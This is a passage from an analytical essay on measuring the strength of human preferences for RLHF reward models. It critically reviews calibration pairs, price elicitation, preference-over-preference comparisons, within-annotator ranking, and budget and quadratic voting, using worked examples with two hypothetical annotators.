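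A developer who keeps annotators' answers to the reference items can also use them to measure how annotators differ. To compare HelpSteer3's two vendors, for example, NVIDIA would need a few dozen shared pairs in a language both groups of annotators read well.

### Rescaling from written explanations

Developers can also use annotators' written explanations to put their labels on a common scale. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tested this on answers to questions about news articles. Eight crowdworkers made 12,600 judgments of how complete the answers were, with five workers judging each answer. For each judgment, they chose "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", listed the missing sentences and explained their choice.

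In one case, annotators noticed the same fault in an answer but graded it differently. Some said the answer was missing major information and others said minor, but several of their explanations mentioned the same omission, that sherpas might not return.

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the article, the label, the explanation and a scoring guide, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The guide, which can be written after the annotators have finished, deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. Three human experts used the same guide to score 145 of the judgments. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mean score, in points.

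| Method | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |

GPT-4 came about as close to the experts' mean as the experts came to one another (7 to 10 points). But most of the improvement came from choosing better fixed scores for the labels, such as 79 instead of 70 for "missing minor". Reading the individual explanations lowered the overall error only from 8.4 to 8.1, and for "missing major" the fixed scores did best. This only weakly supports the idea that explanations correct individual annotators.

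Agreement between annotators, measured by how similarly they ranked the answers, was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adds detail without erasing real differences of opinion. This measure can't show whether the method corrects for strictness, though, because a uniformly harsh annotator ranks the answers in the same order as a lenient one.

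Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful for RLHF. For strength labels, an annotator might write that the losing reply gives the wrong deadline for registering a death, and the model would use the scoring guide to give that fault the same score whoever pointed it out. This makes the numbers comparable because the guide sets how much a wrong deadline matters. The method assumes an underlying true answer that annotators can identify, which suits judgments of completeness. But if Ana and Ben both write "too brisk" and Ana minds five times as much, the method would give them the same score and lose that difference.

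### Calibration pairs for strength labels

A calibration pair for strength labels would be two responses that every annotator compares and whose true difference in value is the same for all of them. This condition is much stricter than agreeing on which response is better.

| Calibration pair | Why the true difference might be equal | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Two grey circles: which is darker, and by how much? | Everyone looks at the same shades | People may use "much darker" and "much better" differently |
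| Two answers to a described user, one with a wrong date | The user's situation fixes the cost of the mistake | People may imagine different consequences |
| Two replies to a described user who has asked for brevity | The user has stated a preference | People may fill in the user's feelings from their own |

Because the gap on the calibration pair is fixed for everyone, the gap, the noise scale and the thresholds can no longer all grow together for one annotator. Suppose we set that gap at 4 units, and Ana and Ben each judge the pair many times without remembering their earlier answers.

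| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response in the calibration pair | 88% | 98% |
| Calibration gap in their own noise units | 2 | 4 |
| Noise scale in common units | 4 / 2 = 2 | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| Calls the better response "significantly better" | 73% | 50% |
| Threshold in their own noise units | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold in common units | 2 | 4 |

If Ana and Ben then prefer different replies to the grieving user, each by 2 of their own noise units, Ana's gap is 4 common units and Ben's is 2, so she cares twice as much. Applying the calibration from circles or dates to the grieving user again assumes response consistency, meaning that each person's noise scale, or at least their threshold, is the same in both tasks.

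Real annotators remember pairs, so a developer would need several different pairs with known differences. One could arrange six pairs, A to F, from the smallest difference to the largest. Annotators could help order them by judging which of two preferences is stronger, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes. If annotators disagree about the order more than chance mistakes would explain, the pairs don't have the same true strength for everyone and shouldn't serve as calibration items. Some inconsistency is normal even with simple items. Benjamin and colleagues' respondents put their groups of three in the intended order only 68% of the time.

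Suppose reference pairs A to F are ordered from the smallest difference in quality to the largest. Ana marks A "slightly better" and B to F "significantly better", while Ben uses "significantly better" only for E and F. Later they disagree about which response in a new pair is better. If Ben says "significantly better" and Ana says "slightly better", Ben has the stronger preference, because the difference he sees is larger than D and the difference she sees is smaller than B. If Ana says "significantly better" and Ben says "slightly better", the difference she sees is larger than A and the difference he sees is smaller than E, so either preference could be the stronger. The margin, scaled and soft-label losses would all favour Ana in that case. Calibration shows that her label doesn't justify this, but only more grades or more information could show who is right.

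### How many items it would take

Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals, even with 18 calibration items each. The typical standard error of a person's stretch was 0.27 and the standard deviation across people was 0.38, so about half of the variance in the estimates was error. In the circles example, Ben's estimated stretch is 0.5, but his true stretch could easily be anywhere from about 0 to 1. Dividing his 20-point gap by his true stretch could therefore give 20 points or several hundred.

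If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 130 items per person, seven times as many as the average HelpSteer3 annotator graded in total. Few developers will pay for that, though it might make sense for a small permanent team.

Group averages are much easier to estimate. With 200 annotators at each vendor, and the same variation as in Benjamin and colleagues' sample, 18 items per annotator would be enough to estimate each vendor's average stretch to within about 0.03. That is precise enough to tell whether one vendor's annotators systematically use stronger labels than the other's.

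Benjamin and colleagues take a similar approach to averages of people's answers. If the average stretch is 1, then

average reported gap = average true gap + covariance of stretch and true gap

The covariance is positive when people with wide scales favour the first response more than people with narrow scales do. Suppose 50 annotators with a stretch of 1.4 favour the first response by 10 points, and 50 with a stretch of 0.6 favour the second by 12. The true average favours the second response by 1 point. But the first group reports a gap of 14 points and the second a gap of 7.2, so the reported average favours the first response by 3.4 points. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the covariance across the whole sample, without dividing anyone's answer by a noisy estimate of their stretch. Their estimators need many people to answer the same question, whereas NVIDIA collected three to five labels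 per pair. A developer with that few labels would have to pool similar pairs or use the method only on a few important ones.

### Contested questions

Calibration items work best on questions with an agreed answer, but developers most need a common unit for contested questions. Even when everyone agrees that a medication dose is wrong, their preferences can differ in strength, since a nurse who has seen the consequences may care far more than a student. We can remove this difference by asking how much worse the answer is for a described patient, but then we are measuring annotators' judgments about that patient instead of their own preferences. This is fine when annotators stand in for the designers. When their own preferences are supposed to count, we learn from the calibration pair only how they use words for strength, and we have to assume that they use those words the same way about themselves.

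The assumption that annotators use the scale the same way across subjects is probably about half true. If strength labels resemble Benjamin and colleagues' slider, calibrating on unrelated subjects would correct about three fifths of the variation in scale use. Calibrating on the contested subject could in principle correct all of it. But people's true preference strengths differ on contested pairs, such as those about how to comfort a grieving person, so the items that could correct the most are also the least reliable for calibration. Benjamin and colleagues describe the same trade-off between vignettes about life satisfaction and questions about circles.

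Another danger is that training can change annotators' answers as well as their vocabulary. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates prefer the gentle reply and 40 prefer the brisk one. If the qualification test includes this pair and its answer key favors the gentle reply, a developer who requires a perfect score hires only the 60. Their choices on similar prompts would be close to unanimous. A pooled reward model that should have learned a gap of about 0.41 would learn a much larger one, and the developer might well take the high agreement as a sign of good training. Worked examples could have the same effect, because annotators who want to keep the job may learn to label gentle replies "much better" without having changed their minds.

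Developers can reduce the risk that calibration changes annotators' preferences by drawing examples and test items only from questions with agreed answers, such as dates, arithmetic and plain instructions. They could also measure this effect by training a random half of the annotators on the strength labels, then giving both halves the same factual and contested pairs. If training only aligned how annotators use the labels, the trained group's labels on the factual pairs would be closer together than the untrained group's, while preferences on the contested pairs would be about the same in both groups. If the trained group's preferences on the contested pairs were closer to the developer's own view, the training would have changed the preferences that annotators reported.

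## Measuring strength without a rating scale

Annotators can report the strength of a preference without using labels such as "significantly better". They can name a price, say which of two preferences is stronger, or divide a fixed budget between several pairs. A developer who already has strength labels can use only the order of each annotator's labels. These methods don't assume that everyone means the same thing by the same words. But they mostly improve what we know about one person's priorities, and comparing two people still requires an assumption or a decision from the developer.

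### Naming a price

Whitfill and Slocum start from the fact that a developer has to choose between whole models. Suppose one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better wording on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

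No training method that uses only binary choices can always select the model the developer prefers. The proof uses an example with two models that differ on two prompts, and two developers who agree that the first model is better on one prompt and the second model is better on the other. One developer cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models. Their recorded choices are identical, so any method selects the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

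This theorem assumes that people make the same choice every time they see a given pair. If they sometimes change their minds, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate reward gaps from how often they do. Whitfill and Slocum reply that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often a person would choose differently. They also point out that the strengths people report have a more peaked distribution than the logistic curve. This is weaker evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve for choices on a given pair and doesn't predict how strengths vary across pairs.

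They propose asking annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and fitting the reward gap to that payment:

loss = (r_preferred − r_other − payment)²

The loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' rewards equals the average payment. If Ana would pay $6 for the first response and Ben would pay $2 for it, the fitted gap is 4. If Ben would instead pay $2 for the second response, the gap is 2. Under the margin loss, the gap keeps widening when everyone agrees, but here it stops at the average payment. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, maximising the resulting rewards selects the model the developer prefers. The proof assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value.

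Five undergraduate and freelance labelers priced the improvement from one response to the other in more than 25,000 pairs. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. The labelers said naming a price made each item take 6% to 10% longer. One high-priced improvement, at 6.34, replaced an error message with a full answer about data structures. A low-priced one, at 0.13, made an accurate answer about nuclear families a little more formal and informative.

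### Do prices predict which model people prefer?

Whitfill and Slocum tested the prices in a simplified setting where labelers could judge whole models. In each case, two models differed on only three prompts. A labeler chose the better response to each prompt, priced each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. The price-based method selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which used only the choices.

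The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The price method was right in 44 of those and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right if the labeler had no preference, which probably happened in 12 cases. Among the other 36, the price method was right in 32 and DPO in 4.

This is good evidence that prices capture trade-offs within a person's judgments, but it probably overstates their advantage. Labelers who had just written down three prices could add them up before choosing a model, which would make the two answers agree even if the prices were careless. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several ways of organising the labeling in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results. A stricter test would collect the overall preference days before the prices.

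The gains were more mixed when a 7-billion-parameter language model was trained on the real prices. The price method favoured the better response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for DPO. With each pair weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The price method did worse than DPO on improvements in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is consistent with training that gives less weight to small improvements.

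On Arena-Hard, the price method won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, which is correct, but both models lost nearly all of their comparisons. They give no margin of error for these figures.

### What happens to the dollar

Whitfill and Slocum say that money offers a natural calibration across labelers, but they divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation. The results are no longer in dollars, and each labeler's prices have the same spread however much that person cares.

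They justify the division with a theorem that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which model is preferred. But the division uses a different number for each labeler, and only one labeler priced each pair in the training data, so it changes how much some prompts count relative to others.

Suppose Ana's prices have a standard deviation of $4 and Ben's have a standard deviation of $1. Ana prices an improvement to one prompt at $4, and Ben prices an improvement to another at $2, so Ana's counts twice as much. Dividing each price by its annotator's standard deviation turns them into 1 and 2, so Ben's now counts twice as much. This corrects an error if Ana tends to write down bigger numbers for the same improvements, but introduces one if she happened to get more serious prompts.

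This dataset needed some adjustment because its numbers were not all dollar amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement set to 1, and they included both kinds of answer. Since they want to learn the developer's preference rather than combine the labelers' own, differences in the labelers' incomes shouldn't count anyway.

A developer who wanted to add up people's own preferences could keep the dollars, but would then have to decide how to treat differences in wealth. If λ is the value of a dollar to a person, then

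payment = difference in value / λ

Multiplying both the difference in value and λ, the value of a dollar to the annotator, by 10 leaves the payment unchanged, so we can't work out either one from the payment alone. Suppose Ana would pay $6 for a brisk reply to a grieving user and Ben, who is much poorer, would pay $2 for a gentle one. In dollars, the brisk reply wins by $4. But if a dollar is worth four times as much to Ben as to Ana, his preference has a strength of 8 on a scale where hers is 6, and the gentle reply should win. λ cancels out when we compare one person's prices, as long as the sums are too small to change what a dollar is worth to them.

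The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no large difference between real and hypothetical payments. If everyone overstated their prices by half, the proportions between them would still be right. But if Ana doubled her prices and Ben didn't, that would be another difference in scale use. The labelers also had to imagine wanting an answer to a question that somebody else had asked.

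Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for accuracy, which they measured by agreement. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Such bonuses encourage labelers to guess what others would say, which makes sense if everyone is estimating the developer's preference, but not if the aim is to learn what each labeler wants.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Putting a number on the strength of a preference is hard, even when the number is an amount of money. Chittepu and colleagues instead propose showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. For example, Ana prefers A to B and C to D, and says the first preference is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so Ana can judge whether correcting a medication dose matters more than removing a typo.

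The weaker preference supplies the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

If the current reward gap for the typo is 1, training pushes the gap for the medication dose above 1, so no one has to decide that "significantly better" means a margin of 3. Training treats the typo gap as fixed because it could otherwise lower the loss by giving the response with the typo a higher reward than the one without it.

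Ana's thresholds no longer matter, because she never uses a strength label. Her answers can also show more than how her preferences rank by strength. If she prefers A to B exactly as strongly as she prefers B to C, then her preference for A over C must be twice as strong as either. If a preference on another prompt is stronger than A over B but weaker than A over C, its strength is between one and two times that of A over B. More comparisons would narrow the range. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons determine a person's rewards up to a linear transformation, leaving only the unit and the zero point free.

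However, if all of Ana's gaps were ten times as large, she would give the same answers, because the order of her gaps would not change. The same is true for Ben, so their answers still don't give their scales a common unit. When two annotators disagree about which preference is stronger, each also gets one vote, however strongly they feel.

The loss doesn't supply a natural unit either. Each label pushes the stronger gap up, and none directly pushes a gap down. Chittepu and colleagues found that unlimited margins made training unstable, so they capped the margins at 10. The size of the learned gaps therefore depends partly on that cap and on the length of training.

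### Tests without human annotators

Chittepu and colleagues expect people to find these comparisons easier than ratings. They cite studies in which best-worst scaling, where people pick the best and worst items from a short list, gave more reliable results than rating scales. But their own experiments used labels from language models.

The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models had scored the responses. In the main experiments, a larger difference between the two responses' scores counted as a stronger preference. In a second set of experiments, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, directly compared 5,000 preferences from the same dataset. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with versions of DPO. AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for length.

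| Method | RewardBench, strength order from scores | AlpacaEval, strength order from scores | RewardBench, strength order from GPT-4.1-mini | AlpacaEval, strength order from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 75.5 | 11.7 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Score difference as margin | 77.5 | 12.4 | 73.8 | 10.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 77.1 | 11.0 | 73.5 | 8.1 |
| Weaker preference as margin | 78.9 | 14.2 | 73.6 | 11.1 |

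The last row is for randomly paired preferences. The method did best on three of the four measures, but its lead on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1-mini's labels was smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 1.2 points. On RewardBench with those labels, all the methods were nearly equal.

Surprisingly, using the order of the preferences worked better than using the exact score differences in the main experiments, even though the order contains less information. One explanation is that random pairing makes strong preferences appear more often as the stronger member of a pair, which gives them more weight in training. Chittepu and colleagues make a related point when they compare the order-based method with the scaled loss.

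An experiment with noisy labels also suggests that the method's gains don't depend much on the order being right. Chittepu and colleagues flipped labels more often when the two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise level, if the two score differences were 4 points apart, the label was correct only 56% of the time. Accuracy on held-out pairs still rose from 67.2% at the lowest noise level to 69.5%, and the win rate against a model trained without margins rose from 56% to 59%. They conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise, but nearly random labels contain little information about strength, so a method that does just as well with them is probably gaining from something else.

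Flipping labels at random, regardless of strength, did more damage. The correlation between the learned and true gaps fell as the noise increased. This correlation is a more direct test of whether the labels convey strength.

These experiments don't show whether people can compare preferences reliably or agree about the order. A useful pilot would give several annotators the same pairs of preferences, repeat some of them, and compare the consistency of their answers with that of ordinary strength labels.

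### Ranking within one annotator's work

*ResponseRank* doesn't require asking annotators a new question if the dataset already contains a sign of preference strength, such as a label or the time an annotator took to choose. It divides each annotator's comparisons into groups and ranks those in each group from strongest to weakest preference. The reward model then learns reward gaps that fit the ranking.

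Each ranking has an extra item at the bottom with a fixed gap of zero, which represents no preference. The probability of a ranking is a product with one factor for each comparison, starting with the strongest:

factor = e^gap / (sum of e^gap over the comparisons not yet ranked + 1)

Suppose Ana marks one pair "clearly better" and another "slightly better", and the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 1. The first factor is e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) = 0.67, and the second is e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.73, so the probability of Ana's ranking is 0.49. If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.22. Training therefore favours larger gaps for the comparisons that Ana ranked higher. For a group with only one comparison, the formula is the same as the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

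Ana's "clearly better" is ranked only against her own labels, so a developer doesn't have to assume it is stronger than Ben's "slightly better". Unlike with the scaled loss, an annotator who always marks "clearly better" gains no extra influence over the reward model, because a ranking needs at least two different labels.

In simulations with response times, the groups helped when annotators had the same underlying rewards but worked at different speeds. *ResponseRank* measures success by the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned reward gaps, where 1 is ideal. In one version with noisy choices and times, the correlation was 0.53 with choices alone. It rose to 0.68 when response times were ranked within groups and fell to 0.38 when times from all annotators went into one ranking. The groups made almost no difference when all annotators worked at the same speed.

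Ranking within groups does not measure how strongly different people feel. The simulated annotators had the same rewards, so every difference between their times came from speed or noise. With real annotators, a pooled reward model combines the rankings as if everyone had the same rewards and ranked with equal noise.

The pooled model can therefore still favour Ana when she and Ben disagree. Suppose Ana marks the first response "clearly better" and Ben marks the second "slightly better". Ana's group has one other comparison, marked "slightly better" with a gap of 1, and Ben's has one other, marked "clearly better" with a gap of 2. If those two gaps stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the disputed pair has a gap of about 0.77 in Ana's favour. The model gives Ana's preference more weight because it is strong by her standards, while Ben's is weak by his, but Ben might still care more about this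 pair than Ana does.

### Stated strength and response time on MultiPref

*ResponseRank* also includes a test on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. Four people judged each pair, but training used only one of their answers, chosen at random. The researchers grouped stated strengths by annotator, and response times by both annotator and text length, because longer texts take longer to read. The table gives average scores over 30 training runs.

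| Sign of strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, training with stated strength improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). About a third of the comparisons could not be paired with a differently labeled comparison from the same annotator, so the model trained on them as plain choices. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the model trained with stated strength reached 73.9% accuracy and the one trained on plain choices reached 70.9%, but a plain-choice model trained for two passes through the data instead of three reached 74.2%.

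Response time did about as badly as a random order. The recorded time included the other questions on the form, such as truthfulness judgments and written justifications, so it is probably a poor measure of how long the choice took. A faster choice could in principle indicate a stronger preference, and timing only the choice would be a better test of this.

Agreement among the four annotators gave the largest improvement, 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. The agreement score is the average of the four annotators' preferences, with a clear preference worth 1, a slight one 0.5 and a tie 0, and opposite signs for opposite choices. But this assigns the same number to everyone's "clear", which the groups were supposed to avoid. The score also depends on both consensus and strength, so four slight preferences for the same response score 0.5, as do two clear preferences for it and two ties.

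### Dividing a fixed budget

On a rating form, an annotator can mark every pair "much better". A fixed budget of points prevents this because giving more points to one pair leaves fewer for the others. Cumulative voting applies the same limit by giving each person a fixed number of points to divide between the options. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) asked survey respondents to vote on public projects by ranking them and by dividing points. Respondents rated how well each method let them express their preferences, giving dividing points 7.63 out of 10 and ranking 6.06, and 75% preferred dividing points.

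A ranking contains no information about strength, so it is a weak baseline. The same respondents also tended to prefer simple methods over complicated but more accurate ones, which matters if annotators have to use the form all day. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), which reviews work on participatory budgeting, says that simpler formats generally take less effort but capture coarser preferences. It mentions a 2015 health-spending study that compared dividing a budget with choosing between pairs.

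The most useful comparison for preference data would be between budgets and strength labels. The same annotators could grade some pairs on a Likert scale and divide a budget of points among other pairs. A developer could then check which answers better predict the annotators' choices between whole models, as in Whitfill and Slocum's trial. A budget could easily predict a person's choices better if it makes them think about trade-offs, or worse if they find it tedious and split their points evenly.

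Cumulative voting can also hide weaker preferences. Suppose Ana prefers one response by 3 on the first pair and by 4 on the second, and each point is equally likely to affect either result. Every point does more for her on the second pair, so she should put all her points there. Her votes would then look as if she had no preference on the first pair.

Quadratic voting measures how strongly people care by charging more for each additional vote. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and v votes cost v². If people can buy votes with money, they should keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. The cost of an extra vote is roughly proportional to the number they already have, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a 2018 proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that, if everyone agrees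 on the chance that an extra vote will change the result, the vote totals match society's true preference. The proof applies to people who trade votes against something else they value. If that is money, the result also depends on how much a dollar is worth to each person.

People with a fixed number of credits and no other use for them should use them all. If Ana has 25 credits for two pairs and her gaps are 3 and 4, she gets the most value by casting 3 and 4 votes, which use 9 + 16 = 25 credits. She would cast the same votes if her gaps were 30 and 40, or 0.3 and 0.4. Her votes therefore show the ratio between her preferences but not their overall size.

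Suppose Ana prefers the first response in both pairs and Ben prefers the second. Ana cares much more about both than he does.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's gap | 30 | 40 |
| Ben's gap | −4 | −3 |
| Total reward | 26 | 37 |
| Ana's votes with 25 credits | 3 | 4 |
| Ben's votes with 25 credits | −4 | −3 |
| Total votes | −1 | 1 |

The total reward favours Ana's choice on both pairs, but with equal budgets Ana and Ben each win the pair they care about relatively more. Ana would need 2,500 credits, a hundred times as many as Ben, for one vote to represent the same gap from either of them. A developer could set that budget only if they already knew how large her gaps are compared with his.

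Requiring each person's squared votes to add up to 25 is also a form of normalisation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* does the same with stakeholders' weights for allocating hearts, except that the squares add up to 1. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, which has nearly the same effect. All three methods give everyone about the same total influence, however strong their preferences are.

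An equal budget also makes votes depend on what else is in the batch. If Ben gets two pairs that differ only in punctuation, he still has 25 credits to spend on them. If his next batch has one pair with a dangerous medical error, any credits he spends on that pair come out of the same 25 he has for the others. His votes are comparable within a batch, but comparing them between batches requires either one budget for all his work or pairs that appear in both batches.

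Equal budgets may still be the right choice, for example if annotators represent a population and a developer wants everyone to have the same influence while letting them spend it on the questions they care about most. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes versions of quadratic voting in which each voter gets the same number of tokens, shareholders get tokens in proportion to their stock, or people buy tokens with money. Each version puts Ana's and Ben's votes in a common unit, but the versions divide influence between them differently, and we couldn't tell from their votes which budget matches how much they care.
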